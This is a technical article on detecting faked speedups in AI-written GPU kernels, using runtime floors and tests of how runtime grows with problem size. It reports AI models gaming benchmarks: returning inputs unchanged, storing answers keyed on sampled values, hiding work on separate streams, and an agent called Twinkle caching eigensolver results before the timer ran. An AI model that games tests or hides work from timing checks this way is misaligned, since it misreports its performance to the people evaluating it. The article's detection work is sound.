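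Rerunning a program on new data is a quick way to check a flagged result. When Budanaz and colleagues deliberately weakened their benchmark by keeping the inputs fixed, a program written by the language model Qwen3.8-27B reached a speedup of 5,309 on a short loop. It had stored its result and recognised the input by its memory address and a few sampled values. On new inputs, the same program was still 20 times faster than the baseline, so some of the speedup was real. Reviewers should also confirm which processor ran the program. Two programs entered in the benchmark as CPU code had run on the GPU in the same package, so the minimum runtime calculated for the CPU did not apply to them.

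Hardware counters, which record events such as the bytes read from main memory, can help narrow down the cause further. In *TileMaxSim*, the measured byte count was within 0.003% of the calculated one. If a suspicious program moved the calculated number of bytes, the timing is probably wrong. If it moved far fewer, either it skipped some data or found it in the cache, or the calculated number was too high.

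### A ReLU kernel with a speedup of 374

The highest speedup observed in *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) was 374x, for a ReLU kernel by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the input has 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, the size that KernelBench uses, the code returns it unchanged. For any other size, it calls a working ReLU kernel. The unchanged input passes the correctness check because the benchmark fills it with random numbers between 0 and 1, and ReLU doesn't change positive numbers. The team exposed the trick by negating the inputs, but the runtime alone would have been enough to flag the kernel.

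The array has 1.61 billion elements, which occupy 6.44 gigabytes in 32-bit form. ReLU must read every element and write as many again, so it has to move 12.88 gigabytes. Zhang and colleagues used an H200, which can move 4.8 terabytes per second, so the minimum runtime is 2.68 ms.

With a minimum runtime of 2.68 ms, a speedup of 374 would require the reference to take at least a second. PyTorch's ReLU is much faster than that because it is already a single kernel that reads the array once and writes it once. The Stanford lab timed KernelBench's enlarged ReLU task at 6.97 ms on an H100, which has slower memory than the H200. If the array is the same size and PyTorch's ReLU runs no faster on the H200, the largest possible speedup is 6.97/2.68, or 2.6.

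On the same assumption, the kernel finished in about 0.019 ms. Processing the array that quickly would require moving 690 terabytes per second, 144 times the chip's peak. No error in the floor could account for this, because the task is so heavily memory-bound that the kernel's arithmetic is irrelevant, and the 50-megabyte cache holds less than half a percent of the data.

### Combining the floor check with other reviews

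Few fakes are so extreme. Hari and colleagues used a three-step process to review attempts by three OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, on 59 KernelBench tasks. Each combination of model and agent setup was allowed up to 40 attempts per task, or 2,360 in total.

1. A floor detector flags runtimes more than 10% below the 16-bit floor.
2. A language model reads the candidate, the reference and an analysis of the operations and bytes that the task should need. It then labels the attempt as having no issues, minor issues or gaming. Minor issues are flaws that hardly affect the speed, such as a slightly different formula that stays within the tolerance. Gaming includes skipping a step, computing only part of the output and returning a stored answer.
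3. An automatic check reads the profiler's list of the kernels that ran. If every name belongs to a standard library, the agent wrote no kernel of its own, and the check labels the attempt PyTorch-only.

Hari and colleagues kept only the attempts with no issues or minor issues. If an attempt was both gaming and PyTorch-only, they counted it as PyTorch-only.

The floor detector rarely fired. Its detections were most visible for GPT-5-mini in a setup that used the floor to guide the search, but even there they were few. Hari and colleagues conclude that most gaming is not fast enough to beat the floor. Their timing method may also have contributed to the low count. They took runtimes from NVIDIA's profiler, and *TileMaxSim* found that the profiler's durations on an H100 were about 1.6 times too long. If their runtimes were inflated to the same degree, the detector would have flagged a kernel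 only if it ran about 1.8 times faster than the floor allows.

The other two steps flagged most of the cases. The table gives their counts for GPT-5-mini with the original prompt and in a second run with a prompt that forbade gaming and PyTorch-only answers. µCUTLASS is a compact language in which an agent can describe a kernel for a compiler to generate. With floor guidance, the agent also uses the gap between its runtime and the calculated minimum to decide what to try next.

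| Agent setup | PyTorch-only, original prompt | PyTorch-only, stricter prompt | Gaming, original prompt | Gaming, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 113 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| With µCUTLASS | 345 | 51 | 50 | 95 |
| With floor guidance | 15 | 10 | 3 | 11 |
| With both | 63 | 26 | 35 | 19 |

The stricter prompt cut PyTorch-only answers from 536 to 95, but gaming rose from 97 to 126, so checking was still necessary even after telling the model not to cheat. The paper's totals warrant some caution because, according to its text, the review removed between 7 and 314 attempts per setup, while its table lists 345 PyTorch-only attempts in one setup.

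Gaming was more common among stronger models. The review excluded 306 attempts by GPT-5.2 with µCUTLASS, about 13% of the attempt budget. In each GPT-5.2 setup, the reviewer found between 104 and 139 constant or stored outputs, which were rare among the weaker models. Once an agent had found an exploit, its later attempts tended to keep it, so one discovery could account for many flags.

The review lowered the average speedup for GPT-5.2 with µCUTLASS from 5.34 to 2.85, and gaming caused most of the difference. With floor guidance as well, the average fell from 3.57 to 2.79. For GPT-5-mini with µCUTLASS, allowing PyTorch-only answers would have raised the average from 1.27 to 2.28. Hari and colleagues excluded those answers because they wanted to measure how well the models write kernels. The answers were correct and really were faster, so this part of the inflation is not evidence of faked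 runtimes.

Hari and colleagues also reviewed the public archive of Sakana AI's kernels, starting with the fastest correct kernel for each task and moving to the next whenever the reviewer rejected one. The archive had correct kernels for 57 of the 59 tasks. The reviewer checked 450 kernels and accepted one for each of 52 tasks, with an average speedup of 1.13. They did not run these kernels, so they did not use the floor detector in this review.

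### Honest programs that beat the floor

An honest program that a check flags is a false positive. The floor check produces several kinds, and most have a simple test.

**Data in the cache.** The minimum is calculated as if every byte came from main memory, but repeated calls on the same 20-megabyte input can read it from an H100's 50-megabyte cache. Clearing the cache before each timed call, as the *SOL-ExecBench* harness does, prevents this and shows whether the runtime rises above the minimum. A harness that also makes fresh copies of the inputs should do so before clearing the cache, because copying brings the data back in.

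Clearing the cache does not fully solve the problem for outputs, because a kernel can finish before the chip has written its results from the cache to main memory. Larger arrays make both effects small. STREAM, John McCalpin's memory bandwidth test, requires each array to be at least four times as large as the cache, or at least 200 megabytes on an H100. The matrices in the Stanford lab's BF16 example are only 34 megabytes each, too small for a reliable bandwidth floor, although the compute floor still holds.

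A transpose can beat the calculated minimum runtime by returning a view of its input, which GPT-5.2 did 44 times in one of Hari and colleagues' setups. A harness can detect a view by comparing the memory addresses of the input and output, then require an ordinary copy inside the timed region and measure again. With the copy, transposing a 4096 by 4096 matrix of 32-bit values on an H100 should take at least 0.040 ms. This test does not show that the output values are correct. The fake ReLU kernel also returned its input's memory, and with a forced copy it would have taken about as long as a real ReLU kernel.

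A floor based on array sizes doesn't account for programs that skip work when the values in the data make it unnecessary. One KernelBench task takes a 32,768 by 32,768 array of random numbers between 0 and 1 and replaces each number with the product of all the numbers up to that point in its row. After about 150 factors, the product is too small for the 32-bit format and becomes exactly zero. A kernel by GPT-5.5 fills the output with zeros in advance and stops reading a row once the product reaches zero. The floor on an H200 is 1.79 ms, but this kernel could in principle finish in about half that time because it needs less than half a percent of the input.

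Zhang and colleagues count this kernel as a hack, and both language models used to review it gave it the same label. One review said the kernel would fail on numbers of 1 or more, which is wrong because it stops only when the product is already zero. The other made the narrower, correct point that PyTorch would return a different answer if an infinity or an invalid number came later in the row. The kernel is correct on ordinary numbers. A test with inputs within 0.1% of 1 would show this, because the product would never reach zero and the kernel would have to read the whole array. Its runtime should then rise above the calculated minimum while its answers stayed correct.

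The calculated minimum may be too high because its byte count includes intermediate results that a fused kernel never writes, or a whole table when the task needs only a few rows. This can be checked by changing the data that the candidate apparently did not read and running the reference again. If the reference's output never changes, those bytes do not belong in the count. A second, independent calculation also helps. In Hari and colleagues' study, a language model wrote the original floor analyses, and the team checked the versions used for detection against SOLAR.

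**Redundant work in the reference.** A better algorithm can beat a compute floor by a wide margin, as the diagonal-matrix kernel did. *Xe-Forge* (2026), a system that uses language models to speed up kernels for Intel GPUs, has a stage that looks for such shortcuts. In one example, the reference multiplies two matrices and then sums each row of the product. The same result comes from first summing the rows or columns of one matrix, depending on its layout, and then multiplying the other matrix by the resulting vector. For 4096 by 4096 matrices, this cuts the work from 137 billion operations to about 50 million. On an H100, the 16-bit compute floor for the original calculation is 0.139 ms, but the shorter one could finish in 0.040 ms, the time needed to read both matrices in 32-bit form. The test is to discard the compute floor and check whether the runtime is still above the bandwidth floor.

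*Xe-Forge* also suggests storing statistics about a model's weights between calls. If the stored result is the vector in this example, later calls don't need to read the second matrix, so they can beat the bandwidth floor too. The answers stay correct until someone changes the weights, which is why Hari and colleagues class cached parameters as a minor issue. A harness can check for this caching by changing the weights between timed calls.

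**Assuming the wrong clock speed can cause a false alarm.** If the minimum runtime is calculated for an H100 at 1,500 MHz but the GPU actually runs at 1,980 MHz, a legitimate compute-bound kernel can finish 24% below that minimum, which exceeds the 10% margin. Locking the clock, as both NVIDIA teams do, prevents this. The alternative is to record the clock speed during the run and recalculate the minimum.

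Overstating the peak rate can also hide fakes. Zhang and colleagues give the H200's peak as 3,958 trillion BF16 operations per second, about four times what the chip can do on ordinary matrices. They do not use the figure to detect hacks, but a minimum runtime calculated from it would be about a quarter of the correct value.

### Large speedups over a slow reference

A program can also show a large speedup without approaching the calculated minimum if the reference is slow. KernelBench's standard protocol runs PyTorch's 32-bit matrix products on the ordinary arithmetic units. A single setting moves them to the Tensor Cores in TF32 mode, with little loss of accuracy for most neural networks. On an H100, a candidate that only turns on this setting and calls the same library can appear up to about seven times faster. Its runtime is real and stays above the minimum for TF32, so a check against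 a correctly calculated minimum will not flag it.

Zhang and colleagues turned the setting on for the reference as well and tested each kernel on additional, hidden inputs. Of the seven language models they evaluated, GPT-5.5 did best. Its average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower on average than PyTorch with that setting on.

The two corrections mostly affected different tasks. On chains of operations, which usually include a matrix product or convolution, the TF32 reference alone cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. On single operations, many of which involve no matrix product, the hidden tests cut it from 1.37 to 1.17, and the TF32 reference then lowered it to 0.90. Across all seven models, only the TF32 reference made a large difference on 53 of the 250 tasks, only the hidden tests did on 29,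 and both did on 6.

A further experiment supports the view that the slow reference explains much of the fall, rather than a lack of skill. When the team repeated the evaluation in BF16, where PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores by default, GPT-5.5 averaged a speedup of 1.63 on chains of operations. Matrix products take less time in BF16, so memory traffic makes up more of the runtime and fusion saves a larger share.

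### Hacks that stay above the floor

The floor check misses any hack that runs slower than the floor. On Hari and colleagues' 59 tasks, the speedup cap averaged 7.46, so a fake speedup of nearly that size could go unflagged on a typical task. A kernel that skips a small step after a large matrix product, such as adding a bias, still does most of the computation and takes most of the full runtime. Lowered precision, the most common hack in *SOL-ExecBench*, does not reduce the mandatory pass.

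A kernel that returns a stored answer can still be slow enough to pass. Suppose it keeps the output from an earlier call and copies it into a new array each time. For the 4096 by 4096 product in 32-bit form, the copy takes at least 0.040 ms on an H100. This can be far below the 16-bit floor of 0.183 ms, so the detector has a good chance of flagging it. For ReLU, the copy reads one array and writes another of the same size, as does a kernel that computes ReLU, so the two have the same floor and their runtimes may be indistinguishable.

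On small tasks, a program can do nothing and still take longer than the calculated minimum, because starting a kernel takes longer than moving the data. Three KernelBench tasks have an output that is always zero, and GPT-5.5 simply returned zeros. Judging from Zhang and colleagues' reported baselines and speedups, these answers took between 11 and 22 microseconds. An H200 can move more than 50 megabytes in 11 microseconds, so the check would miss a similar do-nothing program on any task that moves less. The original KernelBench had dozens of tasks in this range, including a ReLU task that took 13 microseconds on an H100. The Stanford lab has since resized the single-operation and short-chain tasks to take between 1 and 15 ms, which is long enough for the check to catch an empty kernel.

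## Testing whether runtime grows with problem size

Running the same program on increasingly large inputs catches many fakes that stay above the runtime floor. A program that does the full computation has more data to read and more arithmetic to do as the input grows, so its runtime should rise predictably. A program that looks up an old answer takes about as long for a large input as for a small one.

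For a simple kernel, the expected runtime at problem size *n* is

T(*n*) = T_0 + work(*n*) / rate.

T_0 is the launch overhead, the time needed to start a kernel regardless of the amount of data. The work is the number of bytes the kernel moves or operations it performs, whichever takes longer, and the rate is how many it handles per second. Once the work divided by the rate is much larger than T_0, doubling the work nearly doubles the runtime.

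On a graph with logarithmic axes, a runtime that grows as a power of the size forms a straight line. The slope of that line is the scaling exponent. For two measurements, it is

log(T_2 / T_1) / log(*n*_2 / *n*_1).

The exponent is 3 if doubling the problem size makes a program eight times slower, and 0 if doubling it doesn't change the runtime. The table gives the exponents to expect once the launch overhead is negligible.

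| Operation | Measure of size | Expected exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Elementwise, such as ReLU | Number of elements | 1 |
| Reduction, such as summing an array | Number of elements | 1 |
| Matrix times vector | Side of the matrix | 2 |
| Product of two square matrices, memory-bound | Side of the matrix | 2 |
| Product of two square matrices, compute-bound | Side of the matrix | 3 |
| Lookup of a stored answer | Any | 0 |

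The exponent relating runtime to problem size depends on how the tester measures size. For a compute-bound product of square matrices, it is 3 if size means the side length and 1.5 if size means the number of elements.

### An example with ReLU

In 32-bit form, ReLU reads four bytes and writes four bytes per element, so each element adds about 2.4 trillionths of a second at the H100's peak bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. Suppose the launch overhead is 5 microseconds (µs). This is realistic for an H100. In *TaxBreak*, Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) measured about 4.7 µs on that GPU between the call that launches an empty kernel and the kernel's start.

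| Elements | Transfer time | Total runtime | Exponent at this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^14 (16 thousand) | 0.04 µs | 5.04 µs | 0.01 |
| 2^21 (2.1 million) | 5.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 0.50 |
| 2^24 (16.8 million) | 40 µs | 45 µs | 0.89 |
| 2^26 (67 million) | 160 µs | 165 µs | 0.97 |
| 2^28 (268 million) | 641 µs | 646 µs | 0.99 |

Launch overhead and transfer time are equal near 2.1 million elements. Well below that size, a genuine kernel's runtime barely changes with problem size, just like a fake one's. When the size grows 16-fold, from 2^24 to 2^28 elements, the genuine kernel's runtime grows 14.3-fold, which gives a scaling exponent of 0.96. A program that returns a stored answer in about 5 µs at both sizes has an exponent of 0.

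The result depends on T_0, which varies widely with hardware, software and measurement method. On another H100 system, *Characterizing and Optimizing LLM Inference Workloads on CPU-GPU Coupled Architectures* (2025) reports 2.4 µs to launch an empty kernel and 1.2 µs to run it. *Bridging the Vendor Gap* (2026), which describes a port of a particle-physics library to AMD GPUs, reports a launch floor near 35 µs. If the ReLU example had that 35 µs overhead, the exponent for an honest kernel would fall to 0.79 over the same range, and the two times would be equal only at about 15 million elements. A tester should therefore time an empty kernel in the same harness before choosing the sizes.

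Fitting a straight line to runtime against size, without taking logarithms, separates the two terms. The intercept estimates T_0 and the slope estimates the time per element. In the example, dividing eight bytes by the slope recovers the rate of 3.35 terabytes per second. If a fake's runtime rose by only 0.2 µs between 2^24 and 2^28 elements, the calculated rate would be about 10,000 terabytes per second. Such a high rate is weaker evidence of faking than a runtime below the floor, because a genuine program might be inefficient on the smaller input and more efficient on the larger one.

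### Running the test

The method is older than GPU benchmarks. *Empirical Computational Complexity* describes trend-prof, a tool that runs a C or C++ program on inputs spanning several orders of magnitude and fits a power law to the results. It counts how often each block of code runs instead of timing it, which avoids timing noise but requires the source code. Benchmarks that test untrusted code have to measure runtime instead.

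The tool's examples show how much a fitted exponent can differ from theory without any cheating. Selection sort makes exactly *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. Fitted to arrays of 8 to 4,096 numbers, trend-prof gave an exponent of 2.02, and with sizes from 256 to 128,000 it gave 2. For a standard sorting routine, where theory predicts growth proportional to *n* log *n*, the fitted exponent was 1.16. Measuring size by the input file instead of the number of integers caused a larger error. The exponent for selection sort fell to 1.78, because larger files also contained longer numbers. The tool's developers noticed the error because the differences between the data and the fitted line formed a pattern instead of looking random.

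*BigO(Bench)* (2025) applies the same idea to code written by language models. Its framework enlarges different subsets of a program's arguments and finds the complexity class that best fits the runtimes. Varying the arguments separately is useful for kernels too, because a program's runtime might grow with the batch size but not with the length of each sequence.

For a GPU kernel, a reasonable procedure has five steps.

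1. Time an empty kernel, then choose a smallest size at which the expected runtime is about ten times as long.
2. Test at least ten sizes. (Trend-prof does not display a fit with fewer points.) If each is 1.6 times the one before, they cover a factor of nearly 70. Include the benchmark's own size, because some programs behave differently there.
3. Give every timed call new random contents, and clear the cache so that small inputs have no advantage over large ones.
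4. Fit the exponent, look at the differences from the line, and run the reference through the same series for comparison.
5. Repeat the series with the same contents in every call at a given size.

The last step is needed because a test with new contents can miss stored answers. A program that stores answers has to compute a new one when the contents change, so its runtime grows normally and its speedup disappears. Its runtime is flat when the contents repeat. A large gap between the two series suggests that the program is storing answers.

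Very short runtimes are also hard to measure accurately. The harness has to wait for the GPU to finish, and *KernelFoundry* (2026) reports that this wait distorts the timing of fast kernels. Its harness therefore makes several calls before each wait. Each call needs its own input, because otherwise a program could compute the first answer and reuse it for the rest.

### What keeps a runtime flat

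The simplest cause of a runtime that doesn't grow with problem size is a harness that doesn't wait for the kernel to finish. If the harness reads the CPU's clock right after launching the kernel, it measures only the time needed to queue the work, which is about the same for a thousand elements as for a billion. Programmers often make this mistake without intending to cheat.

Moving the work to a second stream has the same effect on a harness that uses GPU timing markers. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to write faster versions of the 250 KernelBench programs, with speed as the reward. In the first implementation, 82 of the 250 generated programs (32.8%) created extra streams, and the reported overall speedup was 18x. KernelBench's timing code waited for the whole GPU only after placing the second marker. The team changed the harness so that the main stream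 waits for the others before the second marker is placed. They found that prompt instructions were not enough to stop the hack.

Li and colleagues also rerun any speedup above 3 on a second GPU of the same type and accept it if the two results differ by less than 10%. This sensibly guards against noise, but a hidden stream would pass the check because it gives the same false runtime on both machines.

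Other teams exclude programs that use streams. In *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, discarded 17 such programs because its harness could not time them reliably. Lin and colleagues ban streams in *SOL-ExecBench* and accept that this rules out some legitimate optimizations, such as running independent kernels side by side. Their harness also forces the GPU to finish all outstanding work, to expose anything still running.

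*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) avoids the problem by timing from outside. It installs the generated kernel in a working AI system, sends a request from a separate process and measures the time until the response arrives. The response needs the kernel's output, so hiding the work on another stream doesn't shorten the measured time. However, if a kernel accounts for only a small part of the response time, even a large speedup may barely change the measurement.

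Some programs do none of the work during the timed call, so their runtime stays flat as the problem grows. Examples are an empty kernel, which takes roughly T_0 at every size, and a placeholder that delays the computation until the correctness check. GitHub users found such a placeholder in the CUDA-L1 code. It stood in for a matrix product and had no memory allocated for the result. The harness now rejects outputs without allocated memory.

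A program can also look at a few elements of its input and guess the rest. One example is a task in GSO, a benchmark that tests how well AI models speed up real software projects. The task involves Hugging Face's Datasets library, which lets a user select rows of a table by listing their numbers. If the numbers are consecutive, the library can take one slice of the table, which is about 100 times faster than collecting the rows one by one, but checking this quickly is difficult. The human expert's solution compares every number with a counter, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a function that checks only the first, middle and last numbers.

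The shortcut fails on the list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4. The first, middle and last numbers are 0, 2 and 4, as they would be for five consecutive rows, so the function accepts the list and the library returns row 3 instead of row 7. GSO's tests used consecutive, reversed and random lists, and a random list almost never passes the three-point check.

A size test on this function needs lists of consecutive numbers. On a random list, the expert's scan also stops almost at once, because it soon reaches a number out of order, so neither runtime grows with the size of the list. On a consecutive list, a correct scan has to read every number, so its runtime grows in proportion to the list's length, while the three-point check takes the same time for five rows as for five million. A constant runtime can still be legitimate if the consecutive numbers are stored as a Python range, which records only the start,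 the end and the step, because a program can check a range in constant time.

A kernel that processes only a fixed fraction of the input, such as one row in ten, still has an exponent of 1, because constant factors don't change how runtime grows with problem size. The floor check is better at catching this kind of fake.

Compilers have long produced flat runtimes by accident. If a test program adds up numbers in a loop and never uses the sum, an optimising compiler may delete the loop, and the program reports the same few nanoseconds for any number of repetitions. Benchmark libraries have functions, such as DoNotOptimize in Google Benchmark, that force the compiler to keep a result. Checking a GPU kernel's output serves the same purpose, as long as the harness checks the output of the timed calls.

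### The eigensolver that ran before the timer started

A case from July 2026 shows how a program can pass every correctness check and stay well above the floor without doing the work in the timed call. GPU MODE, an online community of GPU programmers, was running a contest for eigendecomposition on a B200. Eigendecomposition of a symmetric matrix *A* means finding its eigenvectors, the directions that *A* only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalues, the factors by which *A* scales them. The eigenvectors form a matrix *Q*. Each entry received a batch of matrices and returned their eigenvectors and eigenvalues. The checker confirmed in 64-bit arithmetic that the results reproduced *A* and that the eigenvectors were perpendicular and of unit length.

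The contest ranked entries by the geometric mean of their runtimes on 13 workloads, which ranged from twenty 32 by 32 matrices to eight 2048 by 2048 matrices. One entry appeared in first place at 1.203 milliseconds (ms), ahead of the second-place entry at 7.100 ms.

Twinkle, an AI agent belonging to the programmer Matt Suiche, produced the winning entry. In *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, Twinkle explains how it got the number. It first spent days on a legitimate solver, built around NVIDIA's library routine with special methods for particular kinds of matrices. The best version averaged 29.932 ms, too slow for the top twenty. The agent then read the harness and tried a different approach.

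The harness generated its input matrices once. It passed copies to the agent's program and checked the answers, then timed the program on the same matrices in the same process. During the untimed calls, the program ran a real eigensolver and stored each answer in a Python dictionary, labelled with the shape of the input and 256 numbers sampled from it. During the timed calls, it sampled the input and returned the stored answer with the matching label. The program spent most of the 1.203 ms taking the samples and copying them to the main processor.

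Every output was correct because each stored answer was the decomposition of that matrix. The harness cleared the GPU's cache before each timed call, but that does not erase a Python dictionary or the GPU memory where a program keeps its results. The entry was about 25 times faster than the honest solver, and no eigensolver ran while the timer was on.

The bandwidth floor is the least time a program needs to read the matrices and write the eigenvectors, which take up the same space, along with a short list of eigenvalues. For the central workload, 640 matrices of 512 by 512, the data comes to 1.34 gigabytes in 32-bit form. Moving it takes at least 0.168 ms at the B200's 8 terabytes per second. Four other workloads have the same dimensions and therefore the same floor. The remaining eight have lower floors, and the geometric mean of all 13 is 0.029 ms. The stored answers took 42 times as long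 as that mean, so the floor check alone would not have caught them.

A floor based on operations would be higher but hard to justify, because the number of operations depends on the values in the matrices. The honest solver took 107 ms on ordinary 512 by 512 matrices and 8.39 ms on a batch of the same size whose eigenvalues clustered around 1 and −1.

Testing whether runtime grew with problem size would have exposed the faked speedup. The genuine solver's runtimes ranged from 0.103 ms for the smallest workload to 136 ms for the slowest, a factor of about 1,300. The lookup took 256 samples from every input, so its runtime should have been nearly constant. If it was about 1.2 ms throughout, the lookup was roughly 12 times slower than the genuine solver on the smallest matrices. The leaderboard showed only a single average, so this pattern was not visible there.

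The contest removed the entry. On July 13, the leader stood at 6.598 ms, and Suiche's remaining entry was 27th at 39.976 ms.

### Distinguishing a stored answer from a warm start

Twinkle suggests several easy tests for stored answers. The most obvious is to compare the first call with later ones. In the eigensolver case, the first call on a large workload would have taken tens of milliseconds or more, and later calls about one millisecond.

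A slow first call is weak evidence on its own, because honest programs also do setup work. The agent's honest solver set up NVIDIA's library and reserved working memory the first time it met a new size, and one of the kernels the agent discarded took more than two minutes to compile. A tester can tell the two cases apart by changing the numbers in the input while keeping its size the same. An honest program that has finished its setup stays fast on the new numbers, while a program with a stored answer becomes slow again.

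| Test | Program with a stored answer | Honest program |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same input | Much faster from the second call | Faster only by the setup time |
| New contents, same size | Slow again | Still fast |
| Change only elements that the program does not sample | May return the old answer, now wrong | Correct answer at the usual speed |
| New process for every call | Slow every time | Slower only by the setup time |
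| More different inputs than the store can hold | Slow again | No change |

Retained GPU memory is another sign of a faked speedup. The agent's program kept the central workload's eigenvectors, which occupy 640 mebibytes (MiB), between calls. Legitimate programs also retain working memory, but they can reuse it for each new input of the same size, whereas a store of answers grows with each one. The agent had limited its store to about 900 MiB, too little for two batches of the central workload. Alternating between two such batches should therefore have exposed the stored answers.

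To prevent the hack, Twinkle recommends giving every timed call an input that the program has not seen before. Keeping the random seeds secret is not enough if the harness times the same matrix many times, since the program can save the result from the first timed call and reuse it in the others. The harness of Lin and colleagues shifts each input by 256 bytes between timed calls, which defeats programs that recognise an input by its address but not those that recognise it by its contents, as the eigensolver did. To catch those, Lin and colleagues rely on a language model's review of the source code.

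Storing answers can be legitimate. Twinkle argues that if a service often receives the same matrix, it should return a saved decomposition, and 1.203 ms would be a real measurement of its speed on repeated queries. But the contest was for solvers that start from nothing, and the other entries did the numerical work inside the timed call. A benchmark that allows stored answers can publish two runtimes, one for new inputs and one for repeated ones.

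Even in such a service, this program would have been unsafe. Two matrices that agree at all 256 sampled positions receive the same label, so the program could return the stored result for a different matrix. A safe program would have to compare or fingerprint the whole input, unless the caller guarantees that nothing has changed. For the central workload, reading the whole input takes at least 0.084 ms, which is acceptable. The runtime would then grow with the amount of data. For ReLU, it would grow with the same exponent as the runtime of a kernel that does the computation, so the size test would not detect the lookup.

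### Honest programs with flat runtimes

Launch overhead causes the most common false positive. In the original KernelBench, it can account for most of the runtime of tasks that take only microseconds. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab credits Tri Dao with identifying this problem. In v0.1, the lab enlarged those tasks and shrank the ones that took more than 15 ms.

| Task | Original runtime | Runtime in v0.1 | Increase |
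|---|---|---|---|
| Square matrix product | 0.347 ms | 3.81 ms | 11 times |
| Batched matrix product | 0.104 ms | 8.47 ms | 81 times |
| ReLU | 0.013 ms | 6.97 ms | 530 times |
| Sum of an array | 0.0148 ms | 5.41 ms | 365 times |

The larger sizes also make fakes easier to spot. With a launch overhead of 5 µs, an empty kernel would have shown a plausible speedup of 2.6 on the original ReLU task, but it would show about 1,400 on the enlarged one.

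Launch overhead can dominate much longer runtimes if a program starts many kernels. Vellaisamy and colleagues timed OLMoE, a small open language model, generating ten tokens (fragments of text). It took 2,081 ms with 512 tokens of preceding text and 2,164 ms with 4,096, an exponent of only 0.02 even though nobody was cheating. With a batch of four, OLMoE launched about 9,300 kernels per output token, and at 4.7 µs each the launches alone took 44 ms per token. For a program like this, the effective T_0 is the overhead of one launch multiplied by the number of kernels, and the size test has to use inputs large enough that the computation takes longer than that.

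Runtimes can also rise in steps. A GPU divides a kernel's work into blocks and distributes them among its processors. The B200 has 148 processors, so if each handles one block at a time, 148 blocks take one round and 149 take two. Rounds are larger when processors handle several blocks at once. Problem sizes that need the same number of rounds have nearly the same runtime. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote three kernels for the B200. One part of their attention kernel used only 128 blocks, or 0.17 of a full round, and could have used nearly six times as many without needing a second round. Another kernel used 14,107 blocks, or almost 24 rounds, so one more round would increase its runtime only slightly.

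The eigensolver timings show the same effect. For 40 matrices, doubling the side from 176 to 352 multiplies the number of operations by about eight, but the honest solver's runtime only rose from 5.69 to 12.1 ms, an exponent of 1.1 instead of the theoretical 3. A tester who expected 3 would have suspected an honest program, so it is safer to compare the candidate with the reference or another trusted program on the same hardware.

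Some tasks read a lot of data even when the problem is small. One of the kernels by Luo and colleagues computes a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token to eight of many small networks called experts. The kernel reads about 44 megabytes of weights for every expert in use, however few tokens that expert receives. It took 0.099 ms with 7 tokens and 1.229 ms with 14,107 tokens, which gives an exponent of 0.33. The time to read the weights belongs in the fixed part of the runtime model, along with T_0.

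A transpose that returns a view takes constant time by design. A fake that returns its input unchanged can also take constant time, so a harness has to test the output values as well.

The candidate's algorithm may also need less work than the reference's. On KernelBench's diagonal-matrix task, the reference has an exponent of 3 and the broadcasting kernel an exponent of 2. Li and colleagues report that their system found the same solution, which ran 64 times faster than the reference. A tester should therefore set the minimum exponent at that of the mandatory pass over the data, regardless of the reference's exponent. Zhang and colleagues likewise kept three tasks in their benchmark on which algebraic shortcuts gave more than tenfold speedups, because the outputs still depended on the input.

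A shortcut that works only because of the test data is harder to classify. *Omokage* (2026), a study of AI agents that write scientific GPU programs, reports two examples. In one, models had to find the shortest path between every pair of points in a network. The test data gave each point about 25 connections of length zero, enough to link the whole network, so every shortest path had length zero. Four models exploited this and beat the calculated hardware bound by factors of 24 to 78. Smaller networks with the same distribution of lengths would have fewer zero-length connections per point. If there were few enough, they would no longer link the whole network, and an answer of all zeros would be wrong. A size test that also checks the outputs could therefore have exposed the shortcut.

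In the other example, five models replaced an exact method for solving equations (LU decomposition) with repeated approximation (Jacobi iteration). This beat the bound by a factor of up to 54, but it is slower or fails on other matrices. *Omokage* counts both examples as reward hacking. That label is debatable for Jacobi iteration, because the task description said the matrices had the property that makes it work. After the researchers changed the inputs to resemble real use, neither shortcut beat the bound.

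### Speedups of up to 5,366 from skipping the scores

The largest speedups in Luo and colleagues' study come from a kernel whose runtime barely depends on input length. The kernel is the indexer of DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model that saves time by attending to at most 2,048 earlier tokens at each step. The indexer scores all the earlier tokens and returns the positions of the 2,048 with the highest scores.

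If there are no more than 2,048 tokens, all of them qualify and the scores do not matter. The agents' kernel checks the length and, in this case, skips the scoring and only translates each token's position into its place in memory. The PyTorch reference still does the full calculation.

| Longest sequence in the batch | Workloads | Speedup over PyTorch | Typical runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,024 tokens | 27 | 477 to 3,732 | 0.002 ms |
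| 1,088 to 2,048 tokens | 42 | 816 to 5,366 | 0.004 ms |
| More than 2,048 tokens | 59 | 107 to 756 | 0.020 ms |

In the middle group, runtime grows only with the batch size and the number of positions to return. The exponent for sequence length is therefore about 0, which a simple size test would flag.

The speedups are still genuine. In a sequence of up to 2,048 tokens, every token qualifies by the definition of the task, whatever the data or benchmark. The harness required every returned index to match the reference. It presumably ignored their order, since the kernel cannot rank tokens it has not scored, but order affects the attention result only through rounding. For longer sequences, the kernel calculates the scores and takes longer, as it should. For the short ones, the right measure of size is the number of positions the kernel has to return.

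These speedups are still weak evidence of how well the agents write numerical code. Of the 128 workloads, 69 have only short sequences, so much of the overall speedup of 1,101 comes from one observation about the task and from a reference that ignores it. Even in the group with longer sequences, many batches contain mostly short ones, and in the typical example three of the four sequences skip the scoring. FlashInfer, an established library of attention kernels, is 52 times faster than the same reference, so the agents' kernel is about 21 times faster than FlashInfer's.

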